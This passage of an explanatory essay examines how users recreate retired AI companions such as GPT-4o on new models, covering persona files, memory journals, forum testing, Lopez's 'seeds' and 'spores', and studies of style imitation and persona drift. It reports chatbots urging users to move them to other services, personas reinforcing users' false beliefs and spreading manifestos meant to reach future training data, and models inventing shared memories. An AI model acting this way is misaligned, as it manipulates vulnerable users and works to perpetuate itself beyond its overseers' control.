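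Samples also have limits. Zhan and colleagues found that when the model had too few lines to draw on, it copied style from unrelated ones and sometimes changed the reply's meaning. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested imitation on a much larger scale, with more than 400 writers. Six models, including GPT-4o, each received five pieces by one writer and a summary of what to write next. The researchers then used trained classifiers and measures of style to judge whether the result could pass as that writer's work. The models came reasonably close on news articles and emails but did poorly on blogs and forum posts, where they wrote in an average tone. More samples helped little.

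These results are discouraging because a companion's chat is closer to a forum post than to a news article. They may not carry over fully, though, because the writers were ordinary people. An old chatbot's voice came from a language model and may be more regular and easier to copy. The finding about extra samples also agrees with the diminishing returns that Bigelow and colleagues found, so five well-chosen replies may reproduce the voice nearly as well as fifty.

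Choosing sample replies well partly means getting the proportions right. Rob noticed that Claude Sonnet 4 followed the persona's instructions so closely that habits GPT-4o had shown occasionally appeared all the time, "to the point of obnoxiousness". An instruction such as "tease me" doesn't specify how often. Samples can show the frequency, but only if the user includes ordinary replies as well as favourites. People tend to save the funniest and most affectionate replies, and a model that imitates only those will overdo the humour and affection.

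Users also need to tell the new model what to avoid, because it has habits of its own. Claude and Gemini both began calling Rob "darling", which Lani had never done, so Rob added a line forbidding it. He also gave Gemini a list of stock phrases to avoid and a limit of one or two terms of endearment per reply. Samples of the old model's writing would have been a less direct way to set these rules, because they don't identify what should be left out.

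### Giving the new model a past

A new model has no record of the user's history with the old one. Users supply that history by memory seeding, placing facts and accounts of shared events where the service will retrieve them later. They can add a line to the persona file, upload a journal or ask the chatbot to save a note.

In *Rob and Lani's Guide to Maintaining Journaled Memories For Your AI Companion*, Rob describes a daily routine. At the end of each day, the chatbot writes a dated summary of 300 to 400 words in the third person, and may add a note to its future self. Rob pastes the summary at the top of a file that holds the last 90 days because, in Rob's experience, chatbots handle the top of a long file best. Rob keeps the most important days in a second file and never shortens it.

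The journal soon becomes large. Rob's held 369 kilobytes for about 180 days, or roughly 92,000 tokens at four characters each. By the limits in Rob's migration guide, that is nearly three times what the ChatGPT app could take in at once and just under half of Claude's 200,000 tokens. Rob therefore has the chatbot condense older entries. In one test, keeping only the important days reduced 283 kilobytes to 57, and merging the days into weeks reduced them to 35. Rob calls the first reduction threefold, but by file size it was nearly fivefold, so the condensed journal may have lost more than Rob thought.

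Participants in *Large Language Lovers* kept records in Google Docs and the note-taking program Obsidian and regularly removed outdated entries, often with the chatbot's help. Some home-built systems automate this pruning. Feng and colleagues describe a memory program called Ombre Brain, which lets memories fade unless they are important, emotionally intense or often recalled. Such a program may lose a detail the user wanted to keep and retain a painful one because it was intense.

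#### Loading everything or searching for it

If a history file fits into the context window, every line can affect every reply. A longer file depends on retrieval, which can go wrong even when the journal is accurate. Suppose each day's entry has 2,000 characters, the newest comes first, and the service cuts the file into passages of 3,000 characters. The first passage contains all of 20 March and the first half of 19 March. The second contains the rest of 19 March, separated from its date, followed by all of 18 March. If a search for 19 March finds only the second passage, the model gets half of that day's entry and all of the previous day's. Rob reports this problem, saying that questions about one date bring back incomplete answers or events from the days around it. Condensing the entries makes it worse, because at 400 characters an entry, one passage would cover more than a week.

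Companies and users disagree about how much is lost when a chatbot searches files instead of loading them in full. Anthropic's *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) for Projects*, a help page from March 2026, states that Claude switches to searching a project's files when they approach the context window's limit. This lets a project hold up to ten times as much, and Anthropic promises the same quality. Rob considers retrieval generally inferior because each reply can draw on only a few excerpts from a few files.

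Both may be right, but about different uses. If someone asks when they adopted the dog, the question contains the words to search for. An old friend might also mention the dog unprompted because something in the conversation brought it to mind, and in that case a search has much less to match. Anthropic's help page gives no measurements, and Rob offers only personal impressions. Still, a companion probably depends on unprompted recall more than a collection of work documents does.

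ChatGPT's own memory is also selective. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the service does not search a user's history for every reply, and that what it has learned from past chats can change as it updates what it treats as useful. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports the company's internal test results from June 2026, in which factual recall had risen from 67.9% to 82.8% in a year and adherence to users' preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%. The improved system still missed about one fact in six and more than a quarter of preferences in these tests. Users who care about tone therefore have reason to specify it in the instructions, which apply to every chat, and leave memory for facts.

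#### Why the right voice can have the wrong past

The instructions that create a persona's voice are always in the model's context, but its history may be added only when a search finds it. When the search fails, the model still has a detailed description of an affectionate companion who has known the user for years. Such a companion would remember their first conversation, so the most natural reply is a memory, which the model can easily make up. A better persona may make the invented memory more convincing.

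*When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 89 discussions on RedNote, a Chinese social network, from the months when several companies were withdrawing user-made companions. People reformatted their histories, revised prompts and tested what the new version could recall. Users reported that some services stored the imported records but did not use them when they were relevant, and one user's companion began to mention events that had never happened. Another user found that details from earlier conversations had survived the move. When Rob used Grok, Lani invented answers to almost every question about the past once the files reached 500 kilobytes, and Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, described his dog as a cat.

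An invented memory can also get into the files. Feng and colleagues inspected the code of 12 open-source AI companions and assistants and found that the projects differ in what they store as fact. GAIA, an assistant, records what the user said and excludes the model's own claims. Miru, a companion, also stores the model's impressions of the user, who may never have confirmed them. Porting guides carry a similar risk. Weathergirl's interview asks a chatbot to describe a childhood it never had. That is harmless as fiction, but the same form also asks how the character sees the user. In Rob's routine, the chatbot writes the journal. If it misremembers a day and Rob does not notice, every later model receives the mistake as fact.

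As a partial remedy, Rob instructs Claude to check the current conversation and then search the project files before answering any question about shared history. This makes a search more likely, but Rob says Claude still sometimes fails to read the files properly.

#### Anchor phrases

Most of the people interviewed for *Large Language Lovers* used "anchor words", phrases or shared emotional cues that they repeated to bring back a familiar manner, especially after an update. The template by flamekeptfox also has a place for users to write a phrase or memory that would help when the persona begins to sound flat.

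A phrase of this kind can work in two ways. If it appears in the files, its distinctive wording can help a search find a passage that may contain both the old joke and the old voice. If it appears earlier in the conversation beside replies in the right manner, it can make similar replies more likely. Without the files or the conversation, a new model has only an odd phrase to work from. The study records what users did and believed, but it did not test whether anchor words worked better than asking directly for the old tone.

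### Switching memory off

Rob suggests an easy way to find out whether a persona needs its history. On the old service, the user turns off saved memories and the use of past chats, loads no files, keeps only the custom instructions, and talks as usual in a new chat. The history probably does not matter much if the replies still have depth, but it does matter if they become generic or show no understanding of the user.

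The test removes one ingredient but keeps the old model, so it cannot show how much of the voice came from the model's weights. To measure that, the user has to run the same instructions on the new model with memory off. A user who ran both tests before February 2026 could have told whether GPT-4o's persona was losing its history or its voice in the move to the new model. GPT-4o's users can no longer run the first test in ChatGPT.

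As of late October 2026, ChatGPT users could make a third comparison by starting a temporary chat without personalisation, which leaves out both custom instructions and memories. This chat shows the new model's default manner. Comparing it with a chat that has instructions but no memory shows what the instructions contribute, and turning memory on then shows what the history adds. Replies vary between attempts, so a single chat of each kind is weak evidence.

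The test also carries a risk that Rob does not mention. When a user turns off the setting that lets ChatGPT refer to past chats, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT has learned from them for deletion within 30 days. The chats remain, and ChatGPT may learn from them again if the user turns the setting back on, but it may not pick out the same details. Users who want to keep the current notes can copy them first.

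### A worked example

Suppose a user misses how an older model answered questions about a vegetable plot. Its answers were brief and dry, and sometimes opened with a mock weather forecast. The invented file below turns that style into instructions, one sample and three memory notes.

| Part | Text | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Keep answers to gardening questions under 80 words. | 51 |
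| Instruction | Open about one reply in three with a mock weather forecast for the vegetable bed. | 81 |
| Instruction | Make at most one joke per reply, and keep it dry. | 49 |
| Instruction | If a plan will not work, say so before explaining why. | 54 |
| Instruction | Do not use emojis or exclamation marks. | 39 |
| Sample | Bean bed, Tuesday: slugs moderate, occasionally severe. I would not sow yet. The soil is still too cold, and beans sown now will mostly rot. Give it two weeks, then start them in pots on the windowsill, where the slugs need an invitation. | 238 |
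| Memory note | 14 March 2025: the user named the wheelbarrow Gerald. | 53 |
| Memory note | 2 June 2025: pigeons ate the first sowing of peas. | 50 |
| Memory note | The plot is on heavy clay and faces north. | 42 |

The text is 657 characters long, or 665 with line breaks. Whether it fits depends on the service and the date, because companies often change their character limits.

| Where the text goes | Stated limit | Date and source |
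|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT custom instructions | 1,500 characters in each long field | June 2026, OpenAI |
| ChatGPT custom instructions | 1,500 characters on Free and Go, 5,000 on other plans | August 2026, OpenAI |
| ChatGPT project files | 5 on Free, 25 on Go and Plus, 40 on Pro and organisations' plans | December 2026, OpenAI |
| ChatGPT project instructions | 8,000 characters | 2026, Rob |
| Grok project instructions | 12,000 characters | 2026, Rob |
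| Typical character-chat site | Context of 4,000 tokens | Undated, Weathergirl |

The gardening persona fits into ChatGPT's custom instructions even on the Free plan, with 835 characters to spare. A Weathergirl description of 2,000 characters would need a paid plan above Go. Rob's samples would take between 6,000 and 24,000 characters, at about six characters a word including spaces. That is too long for any plan's custom instructions, so they belong in a project file.

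The gardening file has room for three more samples of the same length. At least two of them should begin without a forecast. If all four samples began with a forecast, they would contradict the instruction to begin one reply in three that way, and the model might well follow the samples. The user should also add "Imitate the style of these replies", because the model may otherwise treat the samples as information about gardening.

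Three questions would then test the three parts. Asking about compost, which isn't in the file, shows whether the voice extends to a new subject. Asking the wheelbarrow's name shows whether the model can use the notes. Asking what happened to last year's carrots shows whether it invents a past, because the notes don't cover carrots. If it makes up an answer, the user can add another line: "If the notes do not mention something, say you do not know." With the extra samples and both new lines, the file comes to 1,478 characters, just within the Free plan's limit.

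## How forums test and spread the methods

Someone who asks the three questions about the vegetable plot tests one file on one model and learns nothing from other people's attempts. On a forum, thousands of people can try different wordings, compare the replies and record what worked. Everyone who reads the forum can then learn a method that almost nobody would find alone.

### What a group adds

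Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each user who experiments has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a method that works, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* users succeeds is then

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

| Users who try | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 10 | about 0.1% |
| 1,000 | about 10% |
| 20,000 | about 86% |
| 50,000 | over 99% |

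If 20,000 people worked separately, they would make two discoveries on average, and nearly all of them would find nothing. When people publish their findings, everyone can use a method that only one person discovered.

A group can also find a working method faster by building on partial successes than by guessing separately. Suppose a method depends on four choices, and a user has a 1 in 10 chance of getting each one right. Guessing all four at once succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts. But if members can recognise a partly successful method and pass it on, each choice takes ten attempts on average, and the whole method takes about 40. Saving these attempts is the main advantage of dating and revising a guide, as flamekeptfox did with the persona template.

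But partial success can be hard to see. In the persona experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, the first few examples hardly changed the model's answers. A user who got two of the four choices right might notice no improvement and discard both.

Comparing results helps a group discard false discoveries. In the first illustration, 20,000 attempts produce about two methods that work. If 1% of the failures also look like successes because the chatbot happened to reply well, the forum receives about 200 false reports as well as the two true ones. A reader who picks a report at random will almost certainly get a method that doesn't work. If a second member tests all 202 methods and is also misled by 1% of the false ones, about two false reports remain alongside the two true ones. A third test almost always removes those too. This takes only about 200 extra trials, but somebody has to run them and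 report the failures.

Forums can also warn their members quickly when a model changes. Suppose a persona normally seems wrong in 1% of conversations, but in 5% after an update. Someone who has one conversation a day will probably notice nothing in the first week, and could not tell a single odd reply from bad luck. If 1,000 such members reported their conversations on a forum, complaints would rise from about 10 a day to about 50 on the first day after the update. Members may then look for faults because others have found them, so a surge of complaints is better evidence of when a model changed than of how much.

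User communities have had many chances to practise recreating chatbots. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company altered or ended its users' relationships with a chatbot. That is roughly one every six weeks across 19 services, and the researchers did not try to find every case. The paper also cites an earlier study of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down in 2023, many of whom tried to recreate their companions on other services. People who learned to move a persona in 2023 could teach others when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o.

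### Where the arithmetic fails

Forum members copy one another, so their attempts are not independent. If 20,000 people use only 200 distinct templates, and their small alterations make no difference, the group has effectively made 200 attempts. Its chance of success falls from about 86% to about 2%. Popular guides help newcomers, but they may also reduce the variety of prompts the group tries.

A method may also depend on the account history of the person who found it. A short text may seem to restore an old voice when much of the effect comes from ChatGPT's memory of months of affectionate conversation, so the same text may not work as well for someone with a new account. Members can check for this by testing a method on several accounts, in new chats with memory switched off, before they recommend it. They also need to record the date and the model, since companies release some updates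 over several days and two members may briefly be using different versions.

Developers can read public forums too. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days of the protests in August 2025. In late September, according to Wu, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on X that emotional conversations were subject to routing, and in November a member of OpenAI's technical staff posted there that GPT-4o was poorly aligned. These people were responding to public opinion rather than disabling a method that users had shared, but a company that follows the discussion can test a published method as easily as any member can. It has little reason to block instructions that only change a chatbot's tone, and more reason to act against instructions that weaken a safety rule.

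Private groups are harder for a company to watch, but their members benefit less from other users' discoveries. If the 20,000 users split into 100 closed groups of 200, the chance that someone finds a working method is still about 86%, but each group has only a 2% chance of finding one. The other groups benefit only if a member shares the method outside the group that found it.

A long search is also hard on the people involved. At one hour per attempt, the 20,000 users in the illustration use 20,000 hours to find two methods. *“Death” of a Chatbot*, which drew on 307,717 posts from five companion forums, found that people who believed a change was reversible could become trapped in cycles of trying to fix it. Each new success story on a forum gives them a reason to try again, even if the story is false.

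### The University of Toronto study

The illustrations are based on the assumption that members spend their time testing and teaching, and two studies of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, give some idea of how much they do. Researchers at the University of Toronto presented one of the studies, *Large Language Lovers*, at the FAccT conference in June 2026. Between October and December 2025, they collected 41,867 entries from the forum (2,464 posts and 39,403 comments), ran a survey and interviewed 13 people. The survey drew 502 responses, but the researchers kept only 43 because so many were spam or of poor quality.

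A computer program was able to group about 2,000 of the discussions by subject. The researchers checked 50 by hand and agreed with the program on 78% of them, so the counts below are approximate.

| Group of discussions | Threads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity and sharing, such as companion photos | 893 | 45% |
| Relationship experiences | 439 | 22% |
| Technical practices and advice | 385 | 19% |
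| Reactions to model changes and limitations | 283 | 14% |

The study reports that the last two groups, which cover model changes and ways to deal with them, make up 33.4% of the threads. Much of that third is not about recreating old behaviour. The group on model changes includes 89 threads on refusals, 60 on routing and 34 on OpenAI and Altman. In the advice group, 156 threads compare models or discuss moving between services, 72 concern memory and continuity, 46 concern system prompts and custom instructions, and 25 concern backups and models run on people's own computers. Only 22 are mainly about customisation and recovery guides, though a forum may not need many guides if thousands of people read each one.

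The threads about model changes used much more negative language than the rest of the forum, while the technical threads were close to neutral in tone. The few threads about customisation and recovery guides were more positive than average. Members seem to have complained in some threads and worked on the problem in others.

When OpenAI released GPT-5, the share of discussion about model changes rose by 0.85 standard deviations, and creative sharing fell by 0.69. Technical advice became more common over the following months. The researchers think the release changed what members talked about, but their sampling may exaggerate the change. Reddit supplies at most 1,000 posts per request, so they took the highest-scoring and newest posts, then added others by the same users. Their sample may therefore contain a larger share of popular posts, such as photographs, from before August 2025 and a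 larger share of everyday questions from the autumn.

The study uses "steering" to mean deliberate steps to create, maintain or recover a companion. Survey respondents reported more steering after disruptive updates and after they joined a community. Joining may have taught them new methods, or they may have joined because an update had upset them and they were already looking for a remedy. The survey recruited mainly through companion communities, so it provides little evidence about people who never joined one.

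Respondents ranked themselves as the main influence on their relationships, followed by the companion and then the company, with online communities lower down. Many preferred to let a companion's character emerge over time rather than direct it. But when an update disrupted that character, interviewees described trying one remedy after another. They took ideas from online communities and from the chatbots themselves, some of which urged users to move them to another service.

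Some members also limit what they will try. One interviewee rejected jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its safety rules, and said using one would be "like trying to hack it". They preferred to guide the companion with respect, negotiation and praise, but had also written prompts to keep safety responses from interrupting their conversations. This person seems to have distinguished steering from jailbreaking by the manner of asking as well as the result. The study quotes only one interviewee on the subject, so it cannot show how many members share the objection.

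As public interest in AI partners grew, the people interviewed came to prefer private or invitation-only forums, where they felt safer from harassment. This makes their methods harder to find for outsiders, including companies, researchers and newcomers who need help. Public forums may increasingly show only part of what their members know.

### What the popular posts contain

An earlier study of the same forum, *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), analysed 1,506 posts from December 2024 to August 2025 that members had ranked highest. The forum had about 27,000 members then, and more than 75,000 by the time of the Toronto study.

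A program sorted the posts into six themes, most of which the researchers then subdivided. Coping with model updates and loss accounted for 16.73% of posts, and 22.22% of those (about 56) covered preservation strategies. About 52 more compared model versions. Another 18.33% of posts were about relationships with ChatGPT specifically, and 27.17% of those (about 75) gave guidance and tutorials. Preservation and guidance together made up about 131 posts, or 9% of the sample. The Toronto team's advice group was about twice as large, but it also covered subjects such as voice settings and included ordinary posts from the months after GPT-5 appeared.

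Members gave practical help in other discussions too. By a separate count, 18.6% of posts offered help to others, while 1.9% warned about risks. Claude Sonnet 4, an AI model, classified the posts, and a second model agreed with it only moderately. Even so, a newcomer would probably see far more advice on continuing a relationship than warnings about it.

Members called a saved description of a companion's style "voice DNA" and pasted it back into the custom instructions whenever the companion drifted. Others described their companions' drift in detail and told the companions which replies sounded right. Shared terms such as "sterile" and "a default bot" make it easier for members to compare results because they are more specific than "it feels wrong".

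The popular posts are weaker tests of the methods. In one, a member said that they and their companion "never lost each other" in the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The member credited a daily ritual and also recommended keeping backups, building a custom GPT and retelling old stories. Anyone who follows all of this advice and succeeds will not know which part mattered. Readers also see fewer reports of failure, because the sample contains only highly ranked posts and the forum welcomes favourable accounts of AI relationships. In a more useful thread, everyone would try one change and post the result, good or bad.

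The forum's rules also affect its evidence. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that moderators ban discussion of whether AI is conscious, and that posts outside designated threads must be at least 95% human-written. Most reports are therefore people's own descriptions of their companions. In other communities, chatbots write much of the material members share, including texts meant to create more personas.

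### Seeds and spores

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Adele Lopez (2025) described such communities and named two kinds of text that circulated in them. A "seed" is a short prompt that evokes a type of persona. A "spore" is a file or set of files that preserves a particular persona so that it can reappear in a later chat or on another service. A companion's persona file and journal, for example, would together be a spore.

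Lopez studied the "Spiral Persona", a mystical character that claims to be self-aware and writes at length about spirals, recursion and consciousness. Lopez found almost no sign of the full pattern before January 2025, then a few cases, then a sharp rise at the start of April. Nearly all cases seemed to begin with ChatGPT, probably GPT-4o. Because of the timing, Lopez suspected the update of 27 March more than the sycophantic one a month later. Activity slowed in August, when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o.

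People spread the texts. A user would report on Reddit that a persona had "awakened", sometimes after trying a seed found online. The user and the chatbot then wrote posts together, and many pairs later made, tested and published their own seeds. They also set up new Reddit forums, Discord servers and websites, partly because moderators elsewhere removed their posts. Most spores were for personal use, although some users distributed theirs widely. People often shared guides detailed enough for non-technical readers to make a spore.

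Some pairs also published long manifestos with the stated aim of getting their ideas into the training data of future models. If that worked, a later model would be more likely to produce the persona, and a user would need a shorter prompt to bring it out. Lopez offered no evidence that it had worked, but recommended that companies remove such material from their training data.

Lopez collected the cases by hand, looking through hundreds and perhaps thousands of possible accounts on Reddit and a few other sites over almost a month. Lopez avoided using AI in case it corrupted or sabotaged the research. The method was good for describing a pattern but cannot show how common it was, because it would miss users who kept their personas private and most people who tried a seed and got nothing. Lopez also found few full transcripts, so it was often unclear what the user had asked for before the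 persona emerged.

These communities only partly resemble r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. Romantic relationships with Spiral Personas were common, but to Lopez's surprise, using AI for romantic or sexual role-play did not seem to make someone more likely to develop a Spiral Persona. An interest in mysticism, heavy cannabis or psychedelic use, and mental illness or neurodivergence appeared to be better predictors. People restoring a lost companion used files similar to those of people spreading Spiral Personas, but for somewhat different purposes.

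### The parasite comparison

Lopez compared the relationship between a user and a persona to symbiosis, and called it parasitism when it harmed the user. A biological parasite does not need to intend harm, and Lopez thought most of these personas probably did not. Lopez considered most cases parasitic because the personas reinforced their users' false beliefs, and the users then spread seeds that produced more personas. Lopez accepted that some cases were harmless or even helpful.

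In a comment on the essay, the blogger nostalgebraist objected that this account left out what the users believed and wanted. If someone thinks that a sentient being is in danger and that posting its words will help, posting them is reasonable. The belief may be wrong, but the behaviour is then closer to misguided altruism than to infection, especially since hosts do not usually choose to be infected. Nostalgebraist compared the account to describing the Bible as a text that infects people and makes them build churches, without mentioning that Christians believe what it says.

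Lopez replied that a relationship can be parasitic even with consent and good motives. An ant infected with a fungus that controls its behaviour might feel happy and want to share the feeling, but the fungus would still be a parasite. Lopez agreed that many users acted from altruism and curiosity, but thought the personas had also given them an inflated sense of their own importance. Lopez had written little about particular delusions in the essay to avoid exposing strangers to hostility or psychoanalysing them.

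Other readers questioned the claim about self-importance, suggesting that a chatbot was more likely to strengthen a belief the user already held. Lopez's published cases rarely show what users believed beforehand, so we can't use them to tell which explanation is right.

One commenter defended the comparison on different grounds, arguing that it is useful to study how an idea copies itself whether or not the idea is true. But nostalgebraist answered that people choose what to copy, so predicting which texts will spread requires knowing why people share them. This seems right for the recreation of GPT-4o. People copy a persona file for a lost companion because they miss the companion, and a guide spreads because its readers hope for the same result. Lopez's reply still matters for judging harm, since people can freely choose to share something bad for them.

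Some readers also compared the seeds to memes, ideas that people copy and alter as they pass them on. Another compared them to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way. A prion carries very little information, because the protein it touches could already take the wrong shape. A seed might likewise only trigger a character that the model had learned in training, which would fit the mixture model's account of how a few sentences can bring back an old persona.

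A forum could test the two comparisons, because they predict different results. Members would give several very different seeds to the same model, in new chats with memory off, and then give one seed to several models. If the persona changes mostly with the seed, much of the character comes from the text, as the meme comparison implies. If it changes mostly with the model, the text is closer to a trigger. In either case, a spore should depend more on its text, because no model can infer a user's pet names and shared history from a general type of persona.

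## How closely the copies match the original

A persona file can give a new model a friendly, recognisable character that is still a poor copy of the old one. How close the copy seems to users depends on what they compare.

| What to compare | A good copy | A failed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Has the same vocabulary, rhythm and layout | Makes the old jokes in the new model's sentences |
| Attitude | Teases, agrees and objects about as often as before | Keeps the pet names but lectures more |
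| Shared facts | Recalls real events and admits gaps | Invents a holiday |
| Long conversations | Stays in character after a hundred messages | Sounds right for ten messages, then like the default assistant |
| Recognition | The user cannot tell it from the original | The user feels that a stranger is answering |

A copy can pass one of these tests and fail another. In *The Invisible Weight of Migration*, a blogger who moved a companion named Caelum away from ChatGPT writes that Caelum could be "very much himself" without any memory feature, and so recognisable even when he could not recall their past. The reverse also happens. In *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, Lin (2025) looked at social media posts from the week GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and concluded that a chatbot someone had personalised for months was not interchangeable even with a fresh GPT-4o, which had the same weights but none of the history.

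### What users report

Adele Lopez is one of the few people to describe trying shared prompts, or "seeds", on a newer model. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez reports trying "a few" on GPT-5 and getting a persona with the right sort of feel about half the time. Users in those communities had complained that GPT-5 was worse at this than GPT-4o, but the result suggests that the seeds still worked to some extent.

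Lopez's account is weak evidence for anything more exact. It gives no count of the seeds that worked. If, for example, three out of six had worked, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. Lopez was also the only judge and describes no comparison with unseeded chats. Recreating one person's companion is also harder than evoking a general type, which is all the seeds had to do. That type was the mystical Spiral Persona, which Lopez thought almost any model would produce fairly easily on request.

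People who have moved a companion to another service give mixed verdicts. One interviewee in *Large Language Lovers*, the University of Toronto study, moved a companion to Grok and found it said the same things as before but was "maybe a little less poetic". Another, who moved a companion to Gemini, had to accept that he would be "a little bit different". Interviewees also thought each service had its own personality. They described Claude as nice and understanding but less spontaneous than their companions had been on GPT-4o, and said Grok had the manner of a "frat-boy".

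The blogger who moved Caelum warns that someone going from Claude to Grok "won't find the exact same voice". Yet in the same post, the blogger says that Grok kept Caelum's voice with no real problems and that different models can produce identical voices, down to the choice of words. The blogger also reports that other people found Grok's version of their partners a caricature. These users may have had different files, companions or standards, but their accounts don't show which of these explains the different results.

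### Whether the wording gives the model away

Researchers can measure wording without asking users. They collect many replies from several models, train a classifier on most of them, and test how often it correctly identifies which model produced each of the rest.

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five models, GPT-4o and four competitors, had written a reply, using 10,000 training replies from each. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy barely fell when the researchers shuffled the words in each reply, so much of the difference lay in vocabulary. But accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the replies, so the models differed in content as well as wording. GPT-4o, for example, tended towards detailed explanations and Claude towards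 short, direct ones.

Instructions about length and format made little difference to how well a classifier could tell models apart. In a similar test with four smaller open models, accuracy was 96.3% without such instructions, 93.0% when the researchers asked for one short paragraph and 91.4% when they asked for plain text, even though the models followed the instructions. Sun and colleagues did not ask any model to adopt a persona, which would alter vocabulary and attitude much more.

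Models from the same company can be harder to tell apart. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), classifiers distinguished GPT-4.1 from the smaller GPT-4.1-mini with 80% to 88% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. For two successive versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy was only 66% to 72%. A later OpenAI model might therefore start out closer to GPT-4o than Claude or Grok would, though nobody seems to have measured this for the models that replaced GPT-4o.

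Samples of a chatbot's old writing help a copy resemble it, but the match is often still poor. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o imitate bloggers without any samples, the real blogger was among a classifier's top five guesses for 17% of the imitations. With five samples, the figure rose to 39%. For news articles, it rose only from 84% to 87%, presumably because the subject matter already helped the classifier identify the writer.

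#### Old conversations as samples

Some users continue an old conversation with the new model. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, tested how this affects style. One model wrote the first four replies of a conversation and another wrote the rest. A classifier then estimated the odds that the first model had written the second one's replies. On average, the inherited conversation multiplied those odds by about 680. The second model was not copying phrases. In one case that Tian checked, only 1.3% of its eight-token sequences appeared in the earlier text.

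The style of the old replies mattered more than their content. When a third model restated them in its own words, much of the effect disappeared. A journal that summarises a companion's chats in the third person may therefore preserve what happened, but it probably loses most of the voice, which survives better in the original chats.

Even so, the imitation was incomplete. When DeepSeek's model took over a conversation from Claude Sonnet, a classifier still recognised 72% of its first replies as not Sonnet's, compared with 97% when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation. Sonnet's influence was strongest just after the switch, although Tian could still measure it six turns later.

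Some models changed much more than others. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol took over from small open models, the odds rose by a factor of only 1.2, compared with about 50 for Claude Sonnet. Tian did not test GPT-6.1 Sol on GPT-4o's writing, but if it responds in the same way, people who continue their old chats in ChatGPT may get less of the old voice than people who take them elsewhere.

Tian also asked two open models to rewrite replies in another model's style, using three sample passages. The models removed much of the replies' original style but did not add the new one, and the results moved towards the rewriting model's own usual style. Rob had the same problem with Claude and Gemini.

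### Models that imitate other models

A model given a persona prompt has to play a whole character, so the closest controlled evidence comes from an imitation game. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) told nine models to pose as one another. The judge was a fresh copy of the model being imitated. It questioned a partner that was equally likely to be an imitator or another copy of itself, then guessed which it was.

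GPT-5.4 fooled its judges in 91% of its attempts at imitation, while the much smaller Ministral 8B managed 38%. Good judges did better in longer conversations. When Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated Claude Opus 4.6, Claude judged correctly 40% of the time after one exchange and 90% after three or more. A single convincing reply posted on a forum is therefore weak evidence of a close copy, because the imitation may fail soon afterwards.

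In another version, the imitator could question a real copy of its target before the game began. After one question, Gemini could imitate Claude without ever being detected. But for some pairs of models, the imitation got worse. After reading the transcripts, Mitropolsky and colleagues suspected that the imitator had exaggerated a few features of the replies it had just seen. People who build a persona from their favourite old replies run a similar risk.

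The game does not show how closely prompts can recreate GPT-4o, which was not among the nine models. Most of the nine were released within a few months of one another, and the judges were language models, not people who had spent a year talking with one. No published experiment seems to have tested, under controlled conditions, how well a newer model imitates GPT-4o when prompted to.

### Why a persona fades

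A copy that starts out close to the original may show persona drift, gradually returning to the model's default behaviour during a long conversation.

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) measured how closely seven models matched the characters they were assigned. They gave each model eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, and held conversations of more than 100 rounds. Some conversations were interviews about the character's life, and others were ordinary requests, such as for recipes and travel plans. The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points and asked the same test questions at each point.

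Ratings of the conversations fell over time on all three measures: knowledge of the character's background, style of speech, and staying in character. The models' personality scores moved away from the character's and towards those of the same model with no persona. A program that looked for wording that distinguished the model with the persona from the model without it found 41% fewer such patterns at the end than at the start. Larger models stayed in character better, but they also drifted.

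The conversations all fitted inside the models' context windows, so the persona description was still there. But the longest conversations ran to between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens. At that length, a 400-token description like Weathergirl's would make up less than 1% of the text. The researchers suggest that the growing text dilutes the description's effect.

The model's own replies may add to the problem, because a reply such as a recipe leaves little room for character, and the mixture model counts each plain reply as evidence for the Assistant. If the instructions make the persona 50 times as likely as the Assistant, and each plain reply multiplies those odds by 0.8, the Assistant becomes the more likely character after 18 plain replies. Replies in character would shift the odds toward the persona, which fits the finding that interviews caused less drift than practical requests.

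Companion chats probably resemble the interviews more than the recipes, so a companion may hold its persona longer than a working assistant would. But Lu and colleagues found that emotional conversations moved models away from the Assistant persona, and the character that emerges may not be the one in the user's file.

#### What reminders achieve

Repeating the description is an obvious remedy, and Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) automated it in *AI YOU Town*. Every ten turns, their system rewrote notes on the character's identity, speaking style, values and recent commitments. The model worked from these notes and the latest part of the conversation. For comparison, they also ran the same characters with one fixed description and the full history.

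| Average rating over 100 turns (1 to 5) | Refreshed notes | Fixed description |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in character | 4.72 | 3.88 |
| Style | 4.38 | 3.47 |
| Knowledge | 4.33 | 3.48 |
| Overall | 4.48 | 3.61 |

A language model gave the ratings. In a second test, seven characters spent 100 turns accusing and persuading one another in the party game Werewolf. Refreshed notes kept personality scores closer to their targets in three of four models but made the scores slightly worse in the fourth.

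The system both refreshed the notes and removed most of the old conversation, and either change could explain the improvement. If the shorter history caused most of the improvement, a user could get much of the benefit by starting a new chat. Users who paste a persona description back into a long conversation refresh the notes but keep the history, so they may see a smaller improvement than the one in the table.

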